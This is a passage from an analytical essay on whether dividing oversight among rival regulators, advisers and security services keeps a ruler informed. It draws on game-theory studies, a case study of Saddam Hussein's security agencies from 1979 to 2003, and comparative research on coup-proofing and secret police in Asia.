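In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) asked whether a government should divide regulation of a firm among several regulators if all of them would take bribes. They found that division can make collusion easier to deter, because regulators with separate tasks and separate ways of monitoring have less room to act in their own interest.

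A regulator who doesn't know what his colleague has found can't tell how much his own silence is worth to the firm. Suppose it is worth 100 if his colleague has found nothing, but only 40 if his colleague has found something, because the firm will then lose most of its advantage anyway. A single regulator who knew everything could demand 100 whenever the firm would pay it. A regulator who knows only his own findings can ask for no more than 40 if he wants to be sure of a deal. The government can then keep him honest with a reward slightly above 40.

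Laffont and Martimort's result requires these "safe" offers, meaning ones the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. Otherwise, with a reward of 50, a regulator could ask for 100 and report the firm if it refused. He would get either 100 or 50, whereas reporting at once would get him only 50. He might hold back if he feared that a firm that refused to pay would expose him. Division therefore works best where asking for a bribe is dangerous.

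### Advisers who want different things

Bribery models assume that a report comes with proof. A ruler often has to rely on an expert's opinion instead, and can't reward the expert for being right because the ruler may never learn the truth. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this situation in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). The experts in their model know the truth perfectly but want to push the decision in a particular direction, and the decision-maker knows the direction each expert favors.

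Suppose that a war needs between 0 and 100 divisions, with every number equally likely, and that a general always wants ten more than the ruler would choose. If the ruler believed exact figures, the general would add ten. The ruler would expect this and subtract ten, and the general would then add more. The general can credibly say only whether the war needs more or fewer than 30 divisions. The ruler sends 65 if he hears "more" and 15 if he hears "fewer", the middle of each range. If the war needs exactly 30, the general wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to misreport.

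Now a second general, who wants 20 more than the ruler does, also advises him, and the two generals speak in turn. Krishna and Morgan showed that the ruler does no better than if he had consulted only the first, even though both generals are well informed. Whenever the first exaggerates, the second likes the result at least as much as what the truth would bring, and usually better, so he has no reason to correct it.

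A treasurer who wants ten fewer divisions would help, because the general's exaggerations hurt him and he has a reason to challenge them. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts with opposite biases always helps the decision-maker. He still doesn't learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once, but he may learn it if the first can answer the second. Roosevelt got something like this when Ickes and Hopkins criticised each other's plans.

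Separating the two generals can also help, at least for a while. Suppose the ruler questions them in different rooms and acts on the lower of their figures. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the ruler will ignore the higher number. But if both add ten, both get a larger army and neither wants to lower his figure. They can do this without meeting if each expects it of the other, which becomes more likely the longer they have served together.

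Marco Battaglini, in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), showed that a ruler can do much better when a decision has more than one part. Suppose he has to set an army budget and a navy budget. The army chief wants ten more for the army than the ruler would choose, but agrees with the ruler about the navy. The navy chief wants ten more for the navy, but agrees with the ruler about the army. The ruler can ask the army chief what the navy needs and the navy chief what the army needs. Neither gains by lying, and the ruler learns both figures exactly, even if each chief wants far more than ten extra for his own service.

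In Battaglini's model, the direction of a chief's bias matters much more than its size. If both chiefs want more for the army, the trick fails because the ruler has nobody to trust about the army's budget. It also fails if each wants to take ten from the other, because both then agree with the ruler about the total but neither is disinterested about how to divide it. A ruler therefore does better with advisers whose interests differ but are not directly opposed, and a fixed budget tends to make them directly opposed.

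Battaglini's model is weak in practice because it assumes both experts know everything. A real army chief may have no stake in the navy budget precisely because he knows little about ships. Krishna and Morgan also assume that the ruler knows his advisers' biases exactly, while a real ruler usually has to guess.

### Agencies that leave the work to each other

Officials can fail a ruler by doing too little, even if they never lie. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed. In his model, a ruler or other political principal decides how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies then choose their policies or how hard to work.

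Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agents disagree with her about policy. It helps less if even one of them has views close to hers, and several agents may then achieve less than one would alone. The likely reason is that an agent who wants the job done also benefits when somebody else does it, which gives him a reason to hold back. An agent who dislikes the policy has no such reason, and would have volunteered little effort anyway.

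A simple calculation, which is not Ting's own model, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a job is worth 100 to an agency if anybody completes it, and takes effort valued at 60. A single agency does the job, since it gains 40. If the ruler assigns two identical agencies, each may hope the other will act. If they cannot coordinate, they settle at the point where working and waiting have the same expected value. Working yields 40 for certain, and waiting yields 100 times the chance that the other agency works, so that chance must be 40%. Both then do nothing in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), so the ruler's success rate falls from 100% with one agency to 64% with two and about 54% with three.

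A clear boundary between the agencies' tasks would be enough to prevent this, because everyone would know which of them had to do the work. But Schlesinger admired Roosevelt's system for its vague boundaries. Vagueness does less harm when officials earn more credit for doing a job themselves than for seeing it done by someone else. Ickes and Hopkins each wanted to build things, so neither was likely to let the other have the money.

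Ting also found that a second agency can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from the first, because the threat of losing the task does some of what a rival would do. Hitler's lenient treatment of losers weakened this threat.

### Guards who add dangers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged nuclear plants to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He described three ways this could happen, and each has a counterpart among a ruler's agencies.

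One danger of duplication is the common-mode error, a fault that makes every component fail at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with aircraft engines. An aircraft with extra engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring it down. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an infiltrator. If 1% of recruits are working for the enemy, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Each additional secret service is also another place where a plot can form, as one did against Hitler in the Abwehr.

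Another is "social shirking", in which guards relax because they expect colleagues to respond. People may also take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The third is overcompensation, in which the people whom the guards protect feel safer and take larger risks. NASA's managers drew comfort from a backup seal before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Similarly, a ruler whose two services agree may attack a neighbour he would have left alone if he had heard from only one.

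How much any of this matters depends on numbers that nobody had. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's argument about shirking was sensitive to how each added guard changes everybody's effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead considered cases in which each addition left everybody with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the results for small forces, assuming that one successful guard is enough and that guards fail independently.

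| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the multiplying versions more plausible, because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces and their managers presumably don't believe that six guards are worth nothing. In all three columns, though, the second guard adds more than any later one.

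Bunn also suggested that each guard might be braver in a larger force. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. In one of his versions, a lone guard is only 10% effective, but each additional guard makes all of them 20% more effective, and a force of nine is almost certain to succeed. Inspectors may behave the same way. An auditor is unlikely to accuse a powerful minister alone, but may do so if he expects others to back him up.

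Larger numbers can also limit the damage a traitor does. A small force may have too few people to require two at every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Numbers help when the others can outvote or overpower the traitor. They help less in protecting secrets, since a single informer can leak them however many loyal colleagues he has.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer. When the number of guards grew but the capacity to supervise them did not, security rose at first and then fell before reaching the target. Administrators in the simulation responded by hiring more guards, which made infiltration worse. Shirking wasted effort and strengthened this effect. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. A simulation can show only that Sagan's assumptions lead to his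 conclusion, and other scholars doubted the assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had made too much of the pitfalls, and Apostolakis, who questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the job alone.

Bunn proposed collecting data. American nuclear plants already staged mock attacks with weapons like those in laser tag, and comparing the results for forces of different sizes would show whether extra guards helped. The guards know these attacks are tests, so they probably shirk less than usual. A ruler could run a similar test by planting a false entry in a ledger and seeing which of his inspectorates reports it.

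### What a case could show

Historians can check these theories' predictions against a ruler's files if they ask what each agency wanted on the particular question. Two officials who hate each other may still both gain from telling the ruler that the war is going well.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests improve the ruler's information | Agencies expose each other's false reports, and later events prove them right | Rivals accuse each other freely, but their charges are mostly false |
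| Shared interests and repeated contact reduce it | Reports grow more alike after agreements or long service together, and differ again when new people arrive | Agencies with close ties keep exposing each other's failures |
| Each added agency needs someone to settle disagreements | Contradictory reports pile up unanswered until somebody gains the time and authority to investigate them | The ruler acts well on conflicting reports without such a person |

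The second prediction is the hardest to test, because reports also grow more alike when both agencies get better at finding the truth. Outside evidence can separate the two explanations. For example, if British records show that Britain controlled a German agent, two German services that vouched for him made the same mistake. The Abwehr's agreement with the Security Service, which reduced their overlap, also fits the prediction.

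Adding inspectors quickly increases the number of disagreements to settle. In the earlier example, reports conflict on 42% of thefts with two inspectors, 63% with three and 75% with four. A ruler with four inspectors therefore has to look into three-quarters of the thefts himself or trust somebody else to do it, and that person becomes another gatekeeper.

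## Saddam Hussein's security services, 1979 to 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had many inspectors, and a gatekeeper who sorted their reports. Saddam became president in July 1979, and no plot from inside the regime removed him before an American-led invasion did in April 2003. His security services had people in every part of the army, but they were much worse at telling him what it could do than at protecting him from plots.

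### Witnesses with something to hide

Much of the evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, a team that the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned to investigate Iraq's banned weapons. Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* dates the group's work from May 2003 to September 2004. *Iraq's Security Services*, an annex to the group's 2004 report, rests largely on interviews with detained former officials. The investigators warned that these men often played down what they had done or known and blamed people who had died or fled abroad.

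Captured documents confirmed some of the testimony, but few covered Saddam's most important decisions. According to another part of the report, *Who Made Iraq's Strategic Decisions and Determined WMD Policy*, he preferred to give orders by word of mouth. Ashes in government offices suggested somebody had burned the files on security policy.

The detainees' accounts were also not independent of one another. They had served the same man, many of them feared prosecution, and it suited them all to describe a country in which Saddam decided everything and nobody dared contradict him. Their agreement that fear made them lie is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study, has a similar weakness because it also relied on interviews with captured commanders. But it made extensive use of Iraqi documents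 and tapes of Saddam's meetings, which were not made for American interrogators.

### Four services

Iraq had four main security agencies. Sassoon (2012) writes in *Security Organizations during the Baʿth Era* that their tasks overlapped by design, so that none could grow strong enough to threaten the regime.

| Service | Origin | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| General Security | 1921, under British rule | Watching the public, opposition groups and minorities; illegal trade |
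| Military Intelligence | 1932, at independence | Neighbouring armies and Kurdish forces; the loyalty of Iraqi soldiers |
| Iraqi Intelligence Service | 1973, from a security unit of the ruling Ba'th Party | Spying and other operations abroad; watching party members and foreign embassies |
| Special Security Organization | After Saddam became president in 1979 | Protecting Saddam and his palaces; watching the other services and the best army units |

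*Iraqi Intelligence Operations and Objectives in Turkey* (Al-Marashi, 2003) shows that several of these agencies grew out of another agency's failure. Saddam created the Iraqi Intelligence Service while he was vice president, after the director of General Security attempted a coup in 1973. Al-Marashi links the Special Security Organization to two later failures. Military Intelligence failed to protect a nuclear reactor from an Israeli air raid in 1981, even though Iran had already tried to bomb it, and two other services failed to prevent an attempt on Saddam's life in 1982. The Iraq Survey Group dates the organization's founding earlier, to soon after Saddam took office in 1979. Al-Marashi relied partly on Iraqi opposition groups, which had their own reasons to portray the regime as frightened, but the pattern resembles Stalin's habit of adding an inspector whenever he stopped trusting the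 last one.

### Who watched whom

The Special Security Organization had more than 5,500 staff and stood above the other services. It heard about all of the Iraqi Intelligence Service's operations but told that service nothing about its own. If the Intelligence Service found a party member plotting against the regime, it normally had to hand over the case. The checking therefore ran mostly in one direction, and the Intelligence Service had little chance to expose the Special Security Organization's mistakes.

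One directorate of the Special Security Organization watched the Republican Guard, an elite force separate from the regular army. Its security officers took a three-month course and were then placed in Guard units down to battalion level. They wore civilian clothes or uniforms without rank, and they did not answer to the unit's commander. An officer who suspected disloyalty in a battalion reported straight to the head of the directorate. This avoided the loss of information that Downs expected when each level of a hierarchy rewrites a report. Before 1991 these officers mainly guarded against foreign spies, but after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait that year and the uprisings that followed, they concentrated on the commanders' loyalty.

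Military Intelligence also had officers in army units down to battalion level, according to Sassoon. By the 2003 invasion, at least five security organisations were watching each senior commander. Some of these organisations sent new spies to report on the spies they already had in his unit. Raad Hamdani, who commanded one of the Republican Guard's two corps, told American interviewers that he made sure every spy attended his staff meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about. A spy who was left out might report that Hamdani was holding secret meetings.

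Saddam had his own son watched too. Qusay, his younger son, became director of the Special Security Organization in late 1991 or early 1992, when he was about 24. Its Security Branch monitored the organisation's own staff and assigned one officer to each of the other branches. The Iraq Survey Group calls the Security Branch Saddam's "window into Qusay's inner circle". The branch's last known head, Qusay's cousin Fatik al-Majid, had almost constant access to Saddam.

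Around the start of 2001, Saddam also put men from his personal guard in charge of the security branches inside the other three services, and they too reported to Fatik. Saddam could then hear of disloyalty without relying on the heads of the services. But all the reports passed through Fatik, so if he had been disloyal or wrong, the separate branches could not have corrected him.

Secrecy among the security services also led to mistakes. Walid Hamid Tawfiq, who directed the Special Security Organization from June 2001 to September 2002, said he lost the job a week after Saddam rebuked him for watching a man who, unknown to Walid, was close to Saddam. Walid may have preferred this explanation to a less flattering one, but such mistakes are likely under Kautilya's rule that spies must not know each other.

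### Ways around the chain of command

Saddam also had second sources on matters other than loyalty. He was pleased when officials bypassed their superiors and wrote or spoke to him directly, because this put another check on the superiors. He said that ordinary Iraqis were his best source of accurate information and that women in the ministries were also very useful.

These back channels probably carried some facts that a timid minister would have left out, but they also carried gossip, as Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan complained. Promises reached Saddam through them more easily than bad news did. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist won his support for an unmanned aircraft over the objections of Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister of military industrialisation. The project never got beyond two prototypes. Huwaysh later called it an expensive failure, as he had predicted, though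 he also had an interest in saying so.

In late 2002 Saddam ordered Huwaysh's organisation to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a virus. Huwaysh thought such favours encouraged badly paid university professors to exaggerate their results. Direct access to the ruler is useful when a minister is hiding a failure, but in these cases it bypassed people who could have told Saddam that an idea was unlikely to work.

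Iraq sometimes had two teams working on the same weapon. In the late 1980s two organisations separately developed chemical shells that kept their ingredients apart until use, and in 1994 Iraq had two competing ballistic missile programmes. The Iraq Survey Group thought the rivalry might have been intentional, though Saddam's secretive way of giving orders could also have produced two teams by accident. A weapons test is harder to falsify than a written report, so Saddam could in principle judge the teams by their results. But because the teams competed on performance, each had little reason to mention problems that both had.

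Saddam's most direct method was checking in person. During the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, he often visited army units, asked pointed questions and gave instructions on the spot. A ruler who talks to ordinary soldiers can at least hear things that their commander left out of his reports, though Han Fei distrusted such visits.

### Half of whatever was hidden

Saddam allowed his officials to grow rich only through him. According to his cousin and adviser Ali Hasan al-Majid, they had to submit regular inventories of their property, could not own more than a "sufficient" amount, and could not register anything in another person's name. Anyone who reported hidden property would receive half of it.

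Suppose an official has hidden property worth 100. As in the earlier bribery example, he must pay a lone witness as much as the witness's reward for reporting him, here 50, so he can buy the witness's silence and keep the other 50. Two witnesses who cannot bargain with each other would cost him the full 100, and three would cost more than he had hidden. But if the witnesses can make a binding deal, 50 is enough to silence all of them.

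The official stood to lose more than his property, because Saddam could punish corruption drastically. Let F be the amount he would pay to avoid the punishment. With n witnesses who cannot bargain together, he can no longer afford to bribe them all if:

50n > 100 + F, or equivalently n > 2 + F/50

If escaping punishment is worth another 100 to him and he can raise the money, it takes five witnesses to defeat him instead of three. Severe punishment may stop many officials from hiding property, but those who have already hidden it will pay more for silence.

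Relatives were the people most likely to know what an official owned, but they often lived off it and so had good reason to keep quiet. They could still inform on one another. In a 1992 case, a woman denounced her father and brother for insulting the regime after her father forbade her to marry a Lebanese businessman. The father and brother each received six months in prison. The case did not involve property, but it shows how a private grudge could lead someone to inform on relatives when money alone might not.

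The rule also discouraged false reports. The informer's reward came out of the hidden property, so he earned nothing by inventing a house. Saddam could have offered a similar reward for proof that a commander's readiness report was false, since anyone can check whether a tank starts, but there is no sign that he did.

### The secretary and the son

Having several services did not help Saddam much if nobody compared their reports. The Special Security Organization had links to every other service, but it checked intelligence officers' loyalty and did not vet their reporting, so a loyal officer could still send in a bad estimate. A National Security Council brought together the heads of the four services, but it met only when problems had built up, and the heads usually took these problems to Saddam instead.

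The presidential secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, screened almost all the written material that the four services sent to Saddam's office. He personally opened letters from the Special Security Organization and the Intelligence Service, dealt with routine matters, and decided what should go to Saddam for action or into his daily brief. Before 2001 he outranked even Qusay, who had to report to him. Even if all four services reported on the same matter, Saddam might therefore see only the account that Mahmud chose.

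Mahmud held this job from 1991 to 2003, and after the war he said that senior officials habitually hid unpleasant facts from Saddam. Others blamed Mahmud. According to Hamdani, some Republican Guard commanders had resolved in December 2002 to tell Saddam the truth about the army, but Mahmud stopped them before the meeting and told them, "You must make him happy," so they lied. The two accounts are compatible, since officers could have preferred to hide bad news even as Mahmud pressed them to do so.

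Qusay became a second gatekeeper. From 1995 he supervised the Republican Guard and directed the organisation that spied on it. If a security officer reported that a Guard division was in poor condition, the report reflected badly on the officer's own chief. Yezhov had held similarly conflicting posts under Stalin.

A former official told the American researchers that at the end of 2000, Saddam learned that about 70 military vehicles would not move and told Qusay to have them repaired. Mechanics received the money, and Qusay's representative later found the vehicles freshly painted, in two rows of 35. At a second inspection, drivers were ordered to move every vehicle to the other side of the park, but none of them started. Qusay had already reported that the vehicles worked, so he told his staff to keep this from Saddam.

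The second inspection uncovered the truth, as a second report should, but its findings reached only the level below Saddam. This account comes from one witness, who blamed Qusay when Qusay was dead and could not answer. The Survey Group warned about this pattern, so the details deserve some caution.

### Good news from every unit

By 1998 Saddam had largely stopped going to see for himself and depended on written reports about units he had once visited. He feared assassination, and gunmen had seriously wounded his elder son, Uday, in December 1996. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, in case the Americans traced the call. Ramadan sometimes needed three days to reach him. Saddam also started writing novels, and according to Huwaysh he came to ministers' meetings without having read his staff's summaries.

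Those reports became less truthful, and Hamdani described one reason. In December 1995 he was the first of three officers to speak at a military conference, and he argued that Iraq could not fight the Americans with heavy armoured units and should train light infantry for guerrilla war. Saddam accused him of thinking like an American. The other two speakers had planned to say something similar but changed their presentations. About two days later the air force, which had been due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, instead told Saddam that its strength would grow.

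Before the conference, several of Saddam's experts had reached much the same conclusion, and at least the air force had its own evidence. Saddam lost the benefit of their agreement because they spoke in turn and could see how he treated the first speaker. If he had collected their papers beforehand, the later speakers could not have adjusted them to suit his reaction, although they might still have guessed what it would be.

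Saddam's inner circle also guessed at what he wanted. He referred foreign policy questions to a committee of four senior men. One of them, Tariq Aziz, said that the other three usually argued for whatever they thought Saddam wanted. A committee like this could agree unanimously and still give Saddam no information beyond what its members thought his opinion was.

Officers had to judge the risk of being honest with Saddam from rumours and a few terrible examples, so they could easily overestimate it. In 1982 Saddam asked his ministers for ideas on ending the war with Iran, and the health minister suggested that Saddam step down temporarily. Saddam had him killed and sent the dismembered body to the minister's wife. But Hamdani rose to command a corps, and the army's chief of staff, who warned in 1990 that the Americans would defeat Iraq in a war over Kuwait, lost only his post. When interrogators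 asked Ali Hasan al-Majid how Saddam treated people who brought bad news, he answered, "I don't know," and the Survey Group concluded that he had never seen anyone bring Saddam bad news.

Iraqi records support the generals' claims about false reporting. A few months before the 2003 invasion, the defence minister sent Saddam a letter praising the eleventh Golden Falcon exercise as the widest and most successful yet. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found no indication that the two corps involved had held any significant manoeuvres in that period. In a recorded review of the 1991 war, the commander of the Republican Guard claimed credit for deploying his men in a way that made American nuclear missiles useless, although the United States had not deployed the missiles he named.

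The Al-Quds Army, a militia Saddam created ostensibly to liberate Jerusalem, shows how large the errors became. His advisers claimed it had seven million members, while the best American estimate is about half a million. During the invasion, a military adviser in central Iraq went to look for 30,000 fighters local party leaders had promised him and found fewer than a tenth of them. At positions that should have held about 200 men, he found fewer than 50, and the leaders assured him the rest were at home or changing shifts.

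### Why plots were easier to find than broken tanks

Saddam's services did much better against conspiracies. In 1996 they infiltrated the Iraqi National Accord, an opposition group based in Jordan, and arrested and executed army officers connected with it, according to Al-Marashi. Several other coup attempts failed in the 1990s, including at least one by members of the Republican Guard. Sassoon attributes the regime's survival largely to its control of the security apparatus. The attack on Uday was a serious failure for the services, but nobody inside Iraq overthrew Saddam in his almost 24 years in power.

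The difference depends a lot on how many people have to keep a secret. One source told the American researchers that the regime wanted one officer in five to report on his colleagues. At that rate, if plotters recruit officers at random, the probability that a plot of k people contains no informer is 0.8 to the power k.

| Officers in the plot | Chance that none is an informer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
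| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

Real plotters can do better than this because they choose relatives and old friends. But they all have to trust one another, and Saddam needs only one honest informer among them. A plotter can also expect a reward for informing, and he may die with the others if he stays silent and the plot fails.

By contrast, when a unit's tanks do not work, hundreds of men may know, but the commander wants a good report, his superiors have already passed on earlier good reports, and a mechanic gains nothing by contradicting them. Extra informers add little if they all have the same reason to keep quiet. In the earlier formula, r was low for conspiracies and high for readiness, even when the same security officers could report on both.

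Qusay also had a strong reason to tell his father about any plot, because a successful coup would probably have killed them both. But reporting that 70 vehicles were broken could lower his father's opinion of him.

Informers do not fully explain Saddam's survival, because he also took precautions that would have worked without their information. He kept the Republican Guard out of Baghdad and denied the army maps of the city. Moving even a minor unit required a chain of approvals that often ended with him. Only the Special Republican Guard, a smaller force screened for loyalty, could operate in the capital, and its commander said that he had no contact with other units. Judging whether this kind of counterbalancing usually prevents coups requires comparing many countries, since Saddam's long rule is only one case.

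Some of these precautions made Saddam's information worse. Seclusion protected him from assassins but ended his inspections. Generals stopped visiting one another because the services treated a friendly visit as possible evidence of a plot. This made it harder for them to align their stories, but it also meant they could not learn from one another when a report was wrong. The commander of the Republican Guard's other corps had to send out reconnaissance troops to find the Iraqi units beside him.

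It is also unclear whether Saddam would have used better information. On a tape from autumn 1990, he told advisers that he had forbidden his intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because such analysis was his own speciality. In 2003 he held several beliefs that accurate figures on tanks would not have refuted: that France and Russia would restrain the United States, that Americans would not accept heavy casualties, and that an uprising at home was the greater danger.

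Saddam may also have known more than his generals supposed. The commander of the air force said that Saddam kept his aircraft out of the 2003 war because he thought them worse than useless against the coalition's, which suggests he had not believed the optimistic report of 1995. But on 30 March, ten days after the invasion began, Mahmud instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning. American tanks were then about a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling and rearming for the final advance.

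## Comparative studies of divided security services, 1999 to 2026

A ruler with a 3% risk of falling to a coup each year has about a 48% chance of lasting 24 years (0.97²⁴), so Saddam Hussein may have lasted that long partly by luck. Comparisons of many countries provide fairly good evidence that rival forces help to defeat coups, but much less evidence that dividing the security services keeps a ruler well informed.

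### Coups attempted and coups that succeed

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stayed in power. Quinlivan counted 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Iraq and Syria had been among the most coup-prone countries in the world, yet each later kept the same ruler for decades. Quinlivan attributes the rulers' survival to five measures. They gave critical posts to relatives or members of their own ethnic or religious group, built a second army beside the regular one, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army and found the money to pay for these measures.

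The security agencies had separate access to the ruler. In Syria, Hafez al-Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself, and reportedly only three or four security chiefs could call him. Quinlivan compares such a system to a market with several sellers of security and one demanding buyer. He argues that competition gives each agency a reason to stay active, which matters because a passive secret police, unlike a passive army, may endanger a ruler by letting a plot grow.

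In 1984 Asad needed some of his parallel armies to stop another. He had fallen ill the year before, and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, four brigades that Asad had created to prevent coups. Asad brought special forces and part of an armoured division to the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff lasted more than a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down.

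Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show how often the same measures fail. None of the three has fallen to a coup, though an invasion removed Saddam in 2003 and rebels overthrew Asad's son Bashar in December 2024.

A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied the two separately, using data from many countries over time and 16 case studies. She found that rulers who counterbalanced the army with other forces faced just as many coup attempts, but that those attempts were less likely to succeed. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

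An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that officers attempt a coup in 6% of years and succeed half the time, so the ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown is 3%. A new guard division that halves their chance of success cuts this to 1.5%. But if the army resents the division so much that the chance of an attempt doubles in the first year, the risk that year is still 3%, and the ruler benefits only if he survives it.

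De Bruin also examined why the attempts fail. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, an earlier study, predicted that rival forces would work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. De Bruin found that they work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist once a coup has begun. A guard division can resist without knowing about the plot in advance. If rival forces had regularly uncovered plots early, attempts should have become rarer. However, rulers who expect coups have the most reason to build such forces, which could hide some deterrent effect. Her results concern armed forces, so they are weaker evidence about secret services like Asad's.

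Other studies have also reached mixed conclusions. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less common but the risk to long-serving rulers remained high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best precaution depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking ones. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces without provoking the army, and emphasizes timing. The period after a failed coup may be a good time, because the ruler has just learned which officers to remove.

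In *Mapping coercive institutions*, De Bruin (2021) published data on how 375 security forces in 110 countries were commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed between 1960 and 2010. The data can show that a ruler had several forces, but not whether he ever compared what they told him.

### What fear of a coup costs a ruler

Greitens (2013) argues in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism* that protection against coups makes a ruler worse informed about the public and more violent towards it. She developed the argument in a later book, *Dictators and their Secret Police*, where she calls the ruler's problem the "coercive dilemma".

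A ruler who fears his own officers and colleagues wants his security services to be fragmented, so that no one chief can use them against him. He also wants them to be socially exclusive, with staff from a group he trusts, such as his tribe or home region. A ruler who fears mass protest needs a coordinated organisation with informants throughout society. Greitens argues that a ruler cannot have both, so he builds for whichever threat seems greater when he takes power. The design is difficult to change later because the services defend their positions. A ruler who has set his services against each other may also take their quarrels as evidence of ambition and divide them further.

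Exclusiveness mainly damages the collection of intelligence, because officers from outside a community don't know its people and get less help from them. Fragmentation mainly damages analysis, because the services don't share what they find. When poor intelligence leaves police unable to identify the organisers of a protest, they may arrest or shoot many other people instead.

Greitens also thinks both features give officers more reason to be violent. Rival services may compete to arrest the most enemies of the state, and officers from a favoured tribe face fewer social consequences for hurting people outside it.

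Fragmentation could hide a popular uprising but still expose a plot among generals. Suppose an analyst can recognise a planned uprising only by seeing two clues together, and each clue reaches one of four services at random. If the services share nothing, one of them will hold both clues only 25% of the time. If three clues are needed, the chance falls to about 6%. But an informer among the generals may report the whole plot at once, so it matters much less which service he works for.

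Greitens accepts this benefit in a footnote, saying that a ruler may want his agencies to report on each other because he learns more about threats from the elite. Her account implies that dividing the services gives a ruler more information about the elite but less about everyone else.

She defines fragmentation by listing the main agencies in each country and asking whether any authority coordinated them. Taiwan counts as unitary after 1955 because its National Security Bureau coordinated the other security agencies, which continued to exist beneath it. Her argument is therefore mainly a warning against having several services when nobody puts their information together, and a much weaker objection to having two services and an office that compares their reports.

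### Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea

Greitens drew on archives, statistics and interviews with more than 140 people to compare three anti-communist dictatorships in Asia.

| Regime | How the services were organised | Pattern of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Coordinated by the National Security Bureau after 1955 | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades of dictatorship |
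| Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos | Several military, police and presidential services, with no coordinating authority | Rose steadily |
| South Korea under Park Chung Hee, then Chun Doo Hwan | Four main services and no coordinating authority under Park; the Defense Security Command in charge under Chun | Rose and fell over time, and varied by region |

The United States pressed all three governments to reduce abuses, so American pressure does not easily explain the differences. Greitens disputes the usual explanation, that rulers become more violent when the public threatens them more. She argues that rulers often misjudge threats, that their institutions change slowly, and that the rulers most worried about the public used less violence. Taiwan is not conclusive evidence for her argument, because the early killings may have removed or frightened people the government would otherwise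 have attacked later.

South Korea also fits De Bruin's distinction between attempts and successes. In October 1979 the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency shot dead both Park and a rival, the chief of Park's bodyguard. Park's divided security services didn't protect him, but his killer failed to take power, and soldiers arrested him within hours. Chun, whose Defense Security Command investigated the murder, seized control of the army that December and soon ruled the country.

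### Fragmentation or exclusiveness

Greitens blames both fragmentation and exclusivity, which she acknowledges usually occur together. A comparison of countries can separate their effects only if some services have one feature without the other.

In the Philippines, the internal security services had one member for every 492 people in 1976 and one for every 1,120 in the 1980s. Greitens treats such low staffing as a form of exclusiveness, because a small service meets fewer people. Violence rose while coverage of the population fell by more than half, and the thin coverage may have mattered as much as the rivalry. Taiwan, with one member for every 132 people, had more than eight times as many staff per head as the Philippines of the 1980s.

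These ratios may be unreliable. The ratio for Saddam's Iraq, one for every 5,090 people, implies fewer than 5,000 staff for a population of about 25 million. Quinlivan attributes about that many staff to Iraq's military security service alone, so the ratio probably leaves out most of the country's security personnel.

A few cases at least partly separate the two features. Chun had a unified system but favoured officers from his own region for key posts. North Korea under Kim Jong Il had informers throughout society, but its services increasingly competed. The regime was also extremely brutal, so a broad network of informers does not by itself keep violence low.

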